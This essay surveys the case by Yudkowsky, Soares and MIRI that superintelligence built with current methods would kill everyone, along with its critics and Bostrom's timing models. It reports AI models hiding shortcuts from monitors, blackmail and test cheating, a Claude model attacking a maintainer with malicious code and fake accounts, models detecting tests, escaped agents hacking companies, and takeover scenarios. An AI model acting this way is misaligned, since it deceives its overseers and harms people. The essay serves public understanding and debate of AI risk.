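# Yudkowsky and MIRI's case that no benefit of AI justifies the present gamble

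## What Yudkowsky and MIRI hold, and how they came to it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hold that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with methods and understanding close to today's, everyone on Earth will almost certainly die. On that view no benefit of AI can justify the attempt, since nobody would be left to enjoy it. They call for an international halt to developing more capable general AI until people know how to build such systems safely, which they hope will happen.

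MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that far outdoes humans in every capacity, including scientific, economic and military ones. A program that beats every chess grandmaster, or proves theorems no mathematician could, would not qualify if people still outdid it at other things. MIRI's researchers do not expect AI to stay at the human level for long. One of their examples is AlphaGo Zero, which in three days went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any human.

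Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, even when it has become more capable than they are. This is difficult because engineers train a modern AI instead of writing its goals in code. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the system would do in circumstances unlike its training. When a weak system turns out to have the wrong goals, its makers notice and try again, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the makers of a superintelligence would not get a second try.

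Yudkowsky has written about these matters for more than twenty years and co-founded MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Soares, its president, worked at Microsoft and Google before he joined the field. According to its December 2024 status report, MIRI spent $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, which is tiny beside the budget of any leading AI company. Yudkowsky has had much more influence than MIRI's size would suggest, and he now regrets some of it. According to a DT Next profile, he introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, and Thiel became the company's first major backer. Sam Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI".

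### An accelerationist changes his mind

Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with the opposite aim. According to MIRI's own history, its goal in those years was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The founders assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral.

Fear also played a part. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reprints a 1999 message in which Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it". He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, possibly as early as 2003, and thought only a greater-than-human intelligence could arrive in time to prevent humanity's end. A year later, his institute guessed that its own AI would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, most likely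 around 2008 or 2010.

None of these forecasts came true. That is a fair reason not to take Yudkowsky's confidence as evidence by itself, but it does not refute the different argument he makes now. The 1999 argument resembles one that people now make to him, that waiting is deadly, so we should build AI quickly and accept the risk.

Yudkowsky changed his mind in late 2002. By then he had accepted that an AI's goodwill would take deliberate work, but he had gone on planning at full speed. In a later essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes looking back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and seeing that, so far as they were coherent, they would have killed everyone. He was most struck that he had claimed to allow for the risk. He had built careful arguments for tolerating the chance of a fundamental mistake, but they had no bearing on whether the mistake would be fatal.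 He reasoned that someone who does not know the rules of a domain also cannot work out the penalty for not knowing them, and that the only policy that could have saved him was to refuse to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe".

Much of the later position is already there, including the distrust of clever arguments for taking a risk. As a general rule, though, the policy would forbid the first trial of any new drug or new kind of reactor, because nobody knows positively beforehand that it is safe, and few people would accept such a ban. To single out superintelligence, Yudkowsky needs two further claims, that a failure would kill everyone and that failure is likely. He has spent most of his career since then arguing for them.

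The institute turned to what Yudkowsky then called "Friendly AI" around 2003. It spent some years building a community of people interested in the problem, then began working on the mathematical foundations of alignment in 2013. In 2017 it added a set of engineering-heavy projects, a push that Soares wrote in December 2020 had "largely failed".

By the spring of 2022 Yudkowsky had given up on success as a practical goal. In a post around April Fools' Day he proposed that people working on alignment should aim to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity". He and Soares later endorsed a comment explaining that the title and one of the answers in the text were jokes and the rest was serious. Yudkowsky measured dignity as the logarithm of the odds of survival, which are *p*/(1 − *p*) if *p* is the chance that humanity survives. Each doubling of the odds counts as one bit, so raising the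 chance from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one bit, the same as raising it from 50% to 67%. The scale gives people a reason to keep working when their best efforts barely change the probability.

The same post shows that he expected little from restraint at the time. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He also rejected the idea that humanity should stake everything on some hopeful assumption because it is doomed otherwise. In his experience, people who reason this way keep making such assumptions and are soon planning for a world that does not exist.

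### The TIME essay

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and within months newspapers and parliaments were discussing extinction from AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, a forum post from the time, lists among the signatories the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk.

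Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In a TIME essay on 29 March, under a headline calling for a complete shutdown, he said that he respected those who had signed and that a six-month pause was better than none. But he thought the signatories understated the danger and asked for too little. He worried about what would come after the "human-competitive" AI that concerned them, and he thought a laboratory might cross the critical line without noticing.

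Yudkowsky bases his estimate of the time needed on how long AI itself took to develop. More than sixty years passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023. He thinks making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it does not kill literally everyone, could "very reasonably take at least half that long", which means three decades or more. He offers this as a reasonable guess, and the comparison is loose, since nothing obvious ties the time people needed to make AI capable to the time they will need to make it safe. He relies more on the point that there would be no second try. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but the first serious failure here would leave no one to learn from it. So he asked for a worldwide, indefinite moratorium that states would be ready to uphold by force.

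He did not expect to get it. In a note added two days later, he wrote that he still expected everyone to die, and that he had worked for twenty years to avoid needing this last resort. But in the months before, some people outside the industry had responded to first hearing about the danger by saying that perhaps nobody should build the thing, and he wrote that this gave him "a tiny flash of hope".

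### MIRI turns from research to politics

That small hope became the institute's strategy. In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced in its *Mission and Strategy Update* that it had changed course the previous year. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, wrote that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. He said that researchers, including MIRI's own, had achieved little relative to what the problem requires, and that most of the field was working on questions other than the central difficulty.

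In the autumn of 2023, a poll of most of MIRI's researchers found a median forecast of nine years until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth. The mean was 14.6 years, and one outlier said 52. On the median forecast, safety research that takes the three decades Yudkowsky estimates could not finish in time unless somebody delayed AGI.

Bourgon therefore put policy first, aiming for an agreement among the major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity's understanding had "drastically changed". Communications came next, as a means to that end. Research continued at a lower priority. MIRI kept some technical alignment work, including its group on the mathematical foundations of agents, which it did not try to enlarge, and added research to support policy. Bourgon thought political efforts were very unlikely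 to succeed, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She argued that MIRI's strength was research, and that technical work aimed at government advisers and laboratories would do more good than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader objected to MIRI's pessimism, arguing that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and that conceptual breakthroughs in science have often come suddenly. Slow progress by so few people is weak evidence that alignment will resist a larger effort, but it is somewhat better evidence that nobody will solve it within nine years, which is all MIRI's case requires. In the same discussion, one of MIRI's defenders conceded that his support for government intervention depended heavily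 on the premise that alignment will not be solved in time.

In May 2024 MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* stated the institute's objective as "Shut it Down". A footnote adds that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic. MIRI's staff planned to speak bluntly to policymakers, their advisers and the general public. They reasoned that other organisations were already making the case diplomatically, and that ordinary legislative bargaining would weaken a strong law until it was useless. As a lesser request, they asked governments and laboratories to prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous development if they later decide to. They also planned a short, powerful book for general readers.

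### The book and its three claims

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, then everyone everywhere will die. They add that they are not exaggerating for effect. Since superintelligence does not exist yet, they argue that governments can still prevent its creation through an international treaty. The treaty would have no end date, though people who understand far more might build superintelligence much later.

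The word "current" refers to methods and understanding, not to a date. The thesis would therefore cover a superintelligence that engineers grew in 2060 with today's kind of training, if they understood it no better than they do now. One built in 2030 after some great advance in understanding might fall outside it. Nor is the thesis a prediction that the chatbots now on sale will kill anyone. This is a sensible way to frame the claim, but the border is vague, because it is unclear how much researchers would have to learn before their methods were no longer "remotely like" the present ones.

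The slogan in the title also combines claims that a reader can accept or reject separately. One is the prediction that the loss is nearly certain if somebody builds superintelligence in the present state of knowledge. It is easy to confuse this with a forecast of what will happen. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported that Soares puts the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even. Those odds are well below near-certainty, but they are consistent with the prediction because humanity might not build superintelligence within ten years, or might stop. The conditional prediction is bolder than the forecast. A review in Lawfare called it unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, on whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and on what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

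Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that the benefits of AI can wait. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to the book, they call "now or never" a false dichotomy and say that they too dream of the futures that superintelligence could bring. They are making a forecast about politics more than about machines, because civilisation would have to last through a long halt and the halt would have to end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has remarked that it is odd for them to propose a treaty of unlimited duration when they apparently want superintelligence eventually. MIRI acknowledged part of this difficulty in 2024, when it admitted that regulators might struggle to tell when it had become safe to go on. Soares suggested making people smarter first, or copying human brains into computers, because success in either would be easier to recognise.

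The last claim is moral. Yudkowsky and MIRI write that nobody has asked the sick and dying, or their families, whether they want those families put in severe danger for the chance of a cure. This objection does not depend on catastrophe being nearly certain. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, once gave governments a figure of 10% for extinction by AI within twenty years. A person who accepts that figure and thinks Yudkowsky's is absurd can still object to a handful of companies running such a risk on everyone's behalf. But the moral claim alone does not settle how far governments should go to stop those companies. People impose small risks of death on strangers whenever they drive, without asking them first. Consent begins to matter a great deal somewhere between that level of risk and a 10% chance of extinction. Yudkowsky and MIRI have had little reason to say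 where, because they think the true figure is close to 100%.

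## Why they expect the gamble to be lost

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. They argue that AI will not stop at the human level, and that engineers grow it instead of designing it. A sufficiently capable system will pursue goals, and today's training will probably leave it with the wrong ones. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would defeat humanity, and people would not get a second try. Their conclusion depends on all of these claims, so critics need to refute only one.

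Kraus (2025) reviewed the book for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. He hardly disputes that superintelligence is possible or that its makers would not understand it. His doubts begin with how difficult alignment is.

### No ceiling and no blueprint

MIRI's argument that AI isn't capped at the human level is mostly about hardware. MIRI says a transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. The birth canal limited how far evolution could enlarge the human brain, but an engineer who wants ten times the computing power can sometimes just connect ten times as many chips. Once AI can do AI research, it can also help build its successors.

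A sceptic can answer that Go, one of MIRI's main examples, has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn by playing itself millions of times, while most of science offers nothing like that. This objection is now weaker in mathematics. Kraus recounts that Sable, the fictional AI that takes over the world in the book, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, and in November 2026 researchers proved the hypothesis with AI. The objection keeps some force for biology or war, where a computer can't check an answer as it can check a proof. Humanity has also survived AI gaining one of Sable's most impressive abilities, because a system can go very far in one field without becoming a superintelligence.

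There is even less dispute that AI is opaque. MIRI's researchers think that better tools for reading a network would not be enough, because the same machinery makes an AI both useful and dangerous, so engineers cannot find a bad part and take it out. Training a model against thoughts that look dangerous may only teach it to stop showing them.

Google has since seen something like this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which engineers meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

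A system can be opaque and still be safe. Nobody can read a pilot's neurons, but airlines learn what they need by watching pilots fly. Pilots are human, though, so passengers already know roughly what pilots want. People can't assume the same familiarity with an AI, so its safety depends heavily on what goals it has and whether its behaviour reveals them.

### What a trained system wants

When MIRI's researchers say an AI has a goal, they mean only that it keeps working toward an outcome as circumstances change. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about winning, but it changes its plans in response to its opponent's moves and keeps heading for checkmate. They argue that any long task in an unpredictable world calls for the same persistence, and companies want agents that finish the job. People can become obstacles to such agents. Even without an instinct for self-preservation, an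 AI with almost any goal is more likely to reach it if nobody switches it off or gives it a different goal, and if it controls more resources.

A blogger who reviewed the book on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that this holds only for unlimited goals. Few of the goals people have in life require conquering the Earth. MIRI's researchers can reply that even a modest goal is more secure without rivals, and that an AI that could easily remove its rivals would have little reason not to. This reply assumes that the AI doesn't care about the people it would remove, so the argument depends again on what training can instil.

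Yudkowsky and Soares draw an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, yet it produced people who love ice cream and use contraception. Sweet and fatty tastes were once a sign of good food, and people still like them even though conditions have changed and the liking is no longer useful. In the same way, engineers who select for helpful and honest behaviour may get a system with a different goal, one that merely coincided with approval during training.

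Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, identify the weakness in this comparison in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They point out that evolution can change only genes, which contain nothing of what a brain learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains an AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. Training is therefore more like learning within a single human life, and upbringing passes on values tolerably well. For example, children raised where everybody condemns lending at interest usually grow up to condemn it too.

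In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a commenter who signs as S.K. replies with an example that suits the essay's argument less well. People go on having extramarital sex in societies that condemn it. Both examples concern humans, who start life with drives that an AI need not have. Barnett and his colleagues have weakened the analogy with evolution without showing that a directly trained network will care about what its trainers care about. But the analogy is too loose to support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however engineers train it.

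The book also likens alignment researchers to alchemists, who failed because nobody had yet discovered nuclear physics. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a post on LessWrong, instead compares them to people trying to create an army that will not stage a coup. These people have plenty of tests, which give moderately promising evidence that the soldiers will usually obey. The army comparison fits the record of the past few years better than alchemy does, but it is only partly reassuring because armies do sometimes stage coups.

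Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism is the chance that AI will do much of the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that humans cannot tell which proposed solutions are right. If humans cannot tell, a long halt would help only if it produced better judges, and Soares does hope to make people smarter first. But the claim that humans cannot judge solutions is too sweeping, because mathematicians regularly check proofs they could not have found.

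### Whether it would win

MIRI's researchers give several reasons why a superintelligence with other goals would get rid of people. It could use the matter in human bodies and farmland for something else. People might build a rival superintelligence. Even if it ignored people, its industry could grow until the waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable. One objection, based on some economists' reasoning, is that the AI would keep people as trading partners, since even a much stronger party can gain from trade with a weaker one. MIRI replies that humans stopped trading with horses once they had cars.

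To judge whether an AI could win, MIRI's researchers ask readers to imagine, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, and so do about two hundred years of thinking each week. They admit that experiments would not speed up nearly as much. They expect such minds to work like the designers of space probes, who plan and simulate at length because every launch is expensive, and to prefer tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments quickly.

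Kaveh (2026), a physicist, complains in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that this is the least worked-out part of the story. A chess spectator can be sure that the better player will win without knowing how they will do it. But in the physical world, somebody has to haul the materials for a machine civilisation across the globe, which takes a long time, and a simultaneous attack everywhere needs preparations that others may notice. Kraus adds that Sable benefits from its victims' carelessness, since its makers ignore warning signs, biological laboratories have poor security, and nobody suspects an AI of starting the plague. Other AIs could also watch a system like Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that those AIs might join it, since nobody would know how to steer them either.

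Kaveh's bottlenecks are a strong objection to a fast takeover, such as the one in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, where an AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons in mid-2030. They are a weaker objection to a patient system that makes itself useful while people build its factories and power plants. An AI far more intelligent than humanity would probably win if it were alone and unwatched, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires it to win almost regardless of how well people prepare.

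### The first failure

Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second try because of a gap between "before", when the AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Barnett and colleagues question why anyone should expect such a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but cannot conquer the world. They expect AIs to pass through a long range of such intermediate levels of power while people watch them and make corrections.

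Even if AI capabilities grow gradually, some system will be the first that could win if it tried, and nobody will have observed a system in that position before. MIRI compares testing earlier systems to testing whether people would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know someone is watching. Slow growth does make the last safe test more like the real situation, so the size of the jump matters, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no measurement of it. Kraus suspects that they assume a leap like the one from chimpanzee to human intelligence.

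If growth is slow, an AI might also attempt a takeover and fail, frightening governments enough to make them act. The Effective Altruism Forum reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that people would shut AI down after such a near miss. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any clumsy disaster to come from a much weaker AI, and they doubt that people would learn the right lesson from it.

Events in the summer of 2026 were a small test of this disagreement. In *One Year Closer*, published with a colleague on the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky and Soares recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. They describe swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and they complain that OpenAI was slow to admit what had happened. They think the year brought the world closer to the disaster they had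 predicted. Governments did not halt AI development in response, but these incidents were far less severe than the worse-than-Chernobyl disaster the reviewer had in mind.

### What present models can and cannot show

The broadest charge from Barnett and colleagues is that no evidence could count against the theory. They point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model repeatedly trained to sound friendly will sound friendly, whatever its goals are. Barnett and his colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office may be planning to poison everybody.

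Probability theory has a standard way to handle such disputes. Evidence changes the odds between two theories according to how strongly each one predicts it:

*new odds = old odds × P(evidence | alien goals) / P(evidence | intended goals)*

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a chatbot's politeness proves nothing if either theory predicts it in 99% of conversations, since the likelihood ratio is then 1. But they also cite misbehaviour as support for their theory, including models that resorted to blackmail in tests and cheated on coding tasks. If such episodes make alien goals more likely, then long stretches without them must make alien goals less likely, a rule Yudkowsky has taught for years. Barnett and his colleagues add that blackmail and flattery are typical human behaviour. S.K. is not much reassured by that, since human drives did not keep the Germans from Nazism.

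Still, the charge of unfalsifiability goes too far. MIRI warned that penalties in ordinary training might hide dangerous thoughts, and Google's accident bore this out. The opposite forecast, that a superintelligence trained by present methods will be friendly, is no easier to test in advance.

Alignment research in 2026 partly supports both sides. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of Anthropic's AI model Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas. One such model's own misbehaviour on a test made of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, although its training had concerned other people's problems. Training directly on cases like the test improved the score but did not help on separate audits. These results are evidence against the view that training never generalizes beyond the cases it covers. But in December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic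 wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic does not seem to have a dependable way to make alignment training generalize.

Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage its safety monitoring in tests Google built to tempt it to do so. The UK AI Security Institute got a worse result in July when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) reports that when researchers later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often, though it often said,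 when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This is close to what MIRI means by an AI that can pass an ethics test without having human values. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would last outside one.

None of these systems is a superintelligence. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* says people are still doing alignment "on easy mode". Experiments on present models can show whether a training method carries over from one kind of situation to another and how often a model's conduct departs from its stated principles, but not what a system would do if it could really take control, which is the case MIRI's prediction depends on.

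### Multiplying the stages

The Effective Altruism Forum reviewer quantifies these doubts by arguing that five things must all go wrong before AI kills or disempowers everyone. If each has a 90% chance of going wrong, the chance that all of them do is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 80% each, it is 33%. The reviewer's own estimates are much lower.

| What must go wrong | Chance, given the rows above | Running product |
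|---|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% | 27% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods fail too | 30% | 8.1% |
| No near miss leads people to shut AI down | 40% | 3.2% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% | 2.6% |

The reviewer regards even 2.6% as an outrageous risk. But the book's thesis concerns what happens *if* somebody builds a superintelligence, so this figure doesn't quite answer it. The 2.6% also factors in whether people build one and whether a scare stops them first. Without those two factors, the reviewer's figures give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%.

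Yudkowsky objects to such calculations in general because anyone can make a conclusion look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination. The hurdles were not independent, because a candidate who clears four of them is evidently stronger than the forecaster thought, and his chance of clearing the fifth should rise. People also hesitate to give any single stage a probability as high as 97%.

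The reviewer did specify that each estimate assumes the other safeguards have failed, but such estimates are difficult to make properly. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than the reviewer thought, so the more sophisticated methods are also less likely to work. If their chance of working in that case is 20% instead of 70%, the total rises from 2.6% to 6.9%.

Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason to distrust a low probability reached by multiplying stages, but it does not justify the high probabilities he needs. For five stages to give 95%, each must average about 99%, or the stages must be strongly correlated. Nothing in the disputes about upbringing, physical bottlenecks or the size of the jump justifies 99%. MIRI's researchers would say that disaster can happen in many ways, while survival requires a long list of things to go right. With five such requirements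 at 80% each, humanity's chance of surviving would be 33%. Multiplying probabilities can therefore make either disaster or survival look unlikely, depending on which one is broken into steps.

### Other people's numbers

Yudkowsky told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, Kraus reports. Most specialists are far less certain. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety, the median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. People usually go into AI safety because they are worried about AI, so these estimates probably lean high. The survey question was also broader than MIRI's, since it included outcomes in which humanity survives but loses control of its future.

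In August 2023, Jan Leike, who was helping to lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, put the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe between 10% and 90%. Geoffrey Hinton, who had suggested 10% to governments, said in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. Pinker (2026) is sceptical of such scenarios in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, and cites the blogger Scott Alexander's estimates of between one in five and one in three as an example. David Dalrymple, a researcher who finds current models more aligned than he expected, still puts the low end of his range at 5%, according to Transformer. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, have tended to put the risk below 1%, though they greatly underestimated AI progress.

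Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts figures like these with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone could repeat his sums, but no such records exist for civilisations that built a superintelligence. A catastrophe probability therefore reflects how convincing somebody finds the arguments. When informed people's estimates differ as widely as 1% and 99.5%, confidence at either end is hard to defend.

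Some of the people in the middle are growing more alarmed. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has argued with Yudkowsky for years about how hard alignment is. In November 2026, he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This worry does not depend on any analogy with evolution. A month before the talk, Google had reported rare cases of such gaming while training Gemini 4 Argon.

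## Whether the possible gains could justify the risk

A person can accept most of MIRI's reasoning about the danger and still want to take the gamble, since everyone alive today will otherwise die and an aligned superintelligence might prevent that. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the book's online supplement that they want superintelligence eventually, but think rushing destroys the benefits along with everything else. They compare rushing to jumping off a cliff because you dislike living at high altitude, when there are other ways down the mountain.

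Yudkowsky and MIRI accept that delay would mean more deaths if superintelligence worked. They reply that a superintelligence that fails would kill those same people. The strength of this reply depends on how likely catastrophe is. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. If a launch today had a 95% chance of killing everyone, it could save at most 5% of those 62 million people on average, so a year's delay would lose about 3 million lives that the launch could have saved. At a 10% risk, the same delay would lose 56 million.

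Yudkowsky and Soares also think sick people have better chances with other research. Gene therapy and cancer vaccines can advance without superintelligence, and narrow AI, built for one field such as biology, can speed up the work. That is plausible for many diseases and less certain for ageing. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky gave two objections to using AI only for tasks that seem safe. He wrote that some of these tasks need powerful thinking that is itself dangerous and that, even more often, the restriction does nothing to stop another developer from destroying the world six months later. A halt that bound every developer would answer the second objection. The first probably does not apply to designing a vaccine, but it may apply to reversing ageing throughout the body.

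Their other suggestion is brain preservation, which uses chemicals and cold to preserve a brain's structure after the heart stops, in the hope that later medicine can revive the person. They argue that an AI able to make people immortal could almost surely restore someone from a well-preserved brain. This assumes that the preserved structure contains the person's memories. In *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), 70.5% of the 312 neuroscientists surveyed agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the connections between neurons and how strong they are. They did not agree on which features are critical, and the median respondent gave about a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain would keep its memories. The animal evidence in *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (October 2026) comes from worms that still showed learned behaviour after being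 frozen and revived. Nobody has independently replicated that experiment, and these worms have about 300 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain.

Very few people have signed up for cryonic preservation, and it offers little protection if the gamble on AI fails. *Cryonics support is a cached thought?*, a LessWrong post, argues that preservation is less attractive if dangerous AI is likely and close, presumably because nobody would be left to revive the patients. Preservation somewhat reduces what its users lose by waiting, but it is not yet a good answer to somebody who is dying now.

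### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom makes the strongest case on the other side. He points out that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as other writers have. A patient who refuses a bypass may live for some months, but his small daily risk of death adds up. The operation could kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many years. Whether and when he should have it depends on how dangerous it is and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

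Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On average they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeded, he assumes it would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy whenever

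*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

On this accounting, the gamble is worth taking at any risk of extinction below about 97%. Even at 95%, the remaining 5% chance of 1,400 years gives 70 expected years, which is more than 40. MIRI's estimate of "upward of 90%" is therefore not high enough by itself to rule out the gamble, but Yudkowsky's 99.5% is, since it leaves only 7 expected years.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the break-even risk would be 33%. People also tend to value the first extra decades more than the last. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He allows for this with a mildly curved utility function from health economics, which by a rough calculation lowers the break-even risk only to about 93%.

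### What waiting costs

Yudkowsky and Soares do not propose never building superintelligence, so the more relevant comparison is with building it later. Bostrom's formula for that adds the years people live while waiting to the years they can expect afterwards:

*expected years = years lived during the wait + P(alive at launch) × P(launch succeeds) × 1,400*

Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, whatever their age. If the launch were 20 years away, an example that is not his own, about 61% of people would live to see it, and the average person would live 15.7 of those 20 years. If the risk has fallen to *p* by then, waiting gives 15.7 + 849 × (1 − *p*) expected years of life.

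Bostrom's death rate overstates how many people would die during the wait. One death per 40 people each year would mean 200 million deaths a year, about three times the real number. The real number is lower because most people alive today are young enough to survive the next 20 years. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 15.5% of 8 billion people would die during the 20-year wait, instead of 39%. The last column of the table uses this lower figure.

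| Risk if launched now | Expected years if launched now | Waiting 20 years wins if risk falls below (Bostrom's death rate) | The same, at today's number of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70 | 93.6% | 95.6%, so no fall is needed |
| 50% | 700 | 19% | 42% |
| 10% | 1,260 | Waiting loses even at zero risk | Waiting loses even at zero risk |

At a 95% risk, a halt would be worthwhile even if it made AI only slightly safer. At a 10% risk, it would not be worthwhile even if it made AI perfectly safe, because too many people would die before the launch. Brain preservation could reverse the result at 10%, but only if the halt removed all the risk and preservation saved about 27% of the people who died during the wait. With Bostrom's death rate, preservation would have to save 72%.

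In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also calculates the best length of delay, assuming that safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. In one version, people value each year 3% less than the year before. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best delay is 17.4 years from a starting risk of 95%, 11.3 years from 50% and 2.6 years from 20%. All three delays end when the risk has fallen to about 15%. From a starting risk of 95%, the best delay is 93 years if research removes only a hundredth each year, and it is best never to launch if research removes nothing.

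Under Bostrom's own model, a long halt is the best choice for anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view of the risk and expects slow but real progress on safety. Bostrom himself expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so he would hurry to that point and then pause for months or a few years, though he warns that a badly run pause could do harm. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that a system at that point may already be able to kill everyone.

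Bostrom agrees with Yudkowsky and MIRI that better medicine would make waiting less harmful. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, since most people alive now could still expect to be alive then. But he doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach the whole world.

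### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. An impersonal view counts these people too. Bostrom left that view for future work, although he had argued from it years before in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). There he accepted that every year of delay in settling space loses an enormous number of possible happy lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so he concluded that the chance of settling space at all matters far more than the date. If a civilisation could flourish for a billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

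On this view, the main drawback of a halt is the chance that something else destroys civilisation in the meantime. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of doing so each year. A 50-year halt then adds a 4.9% chance of losing everything, but it is still worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI from 10% to below 5.4%. Never building superintelligence could also be a great loss.

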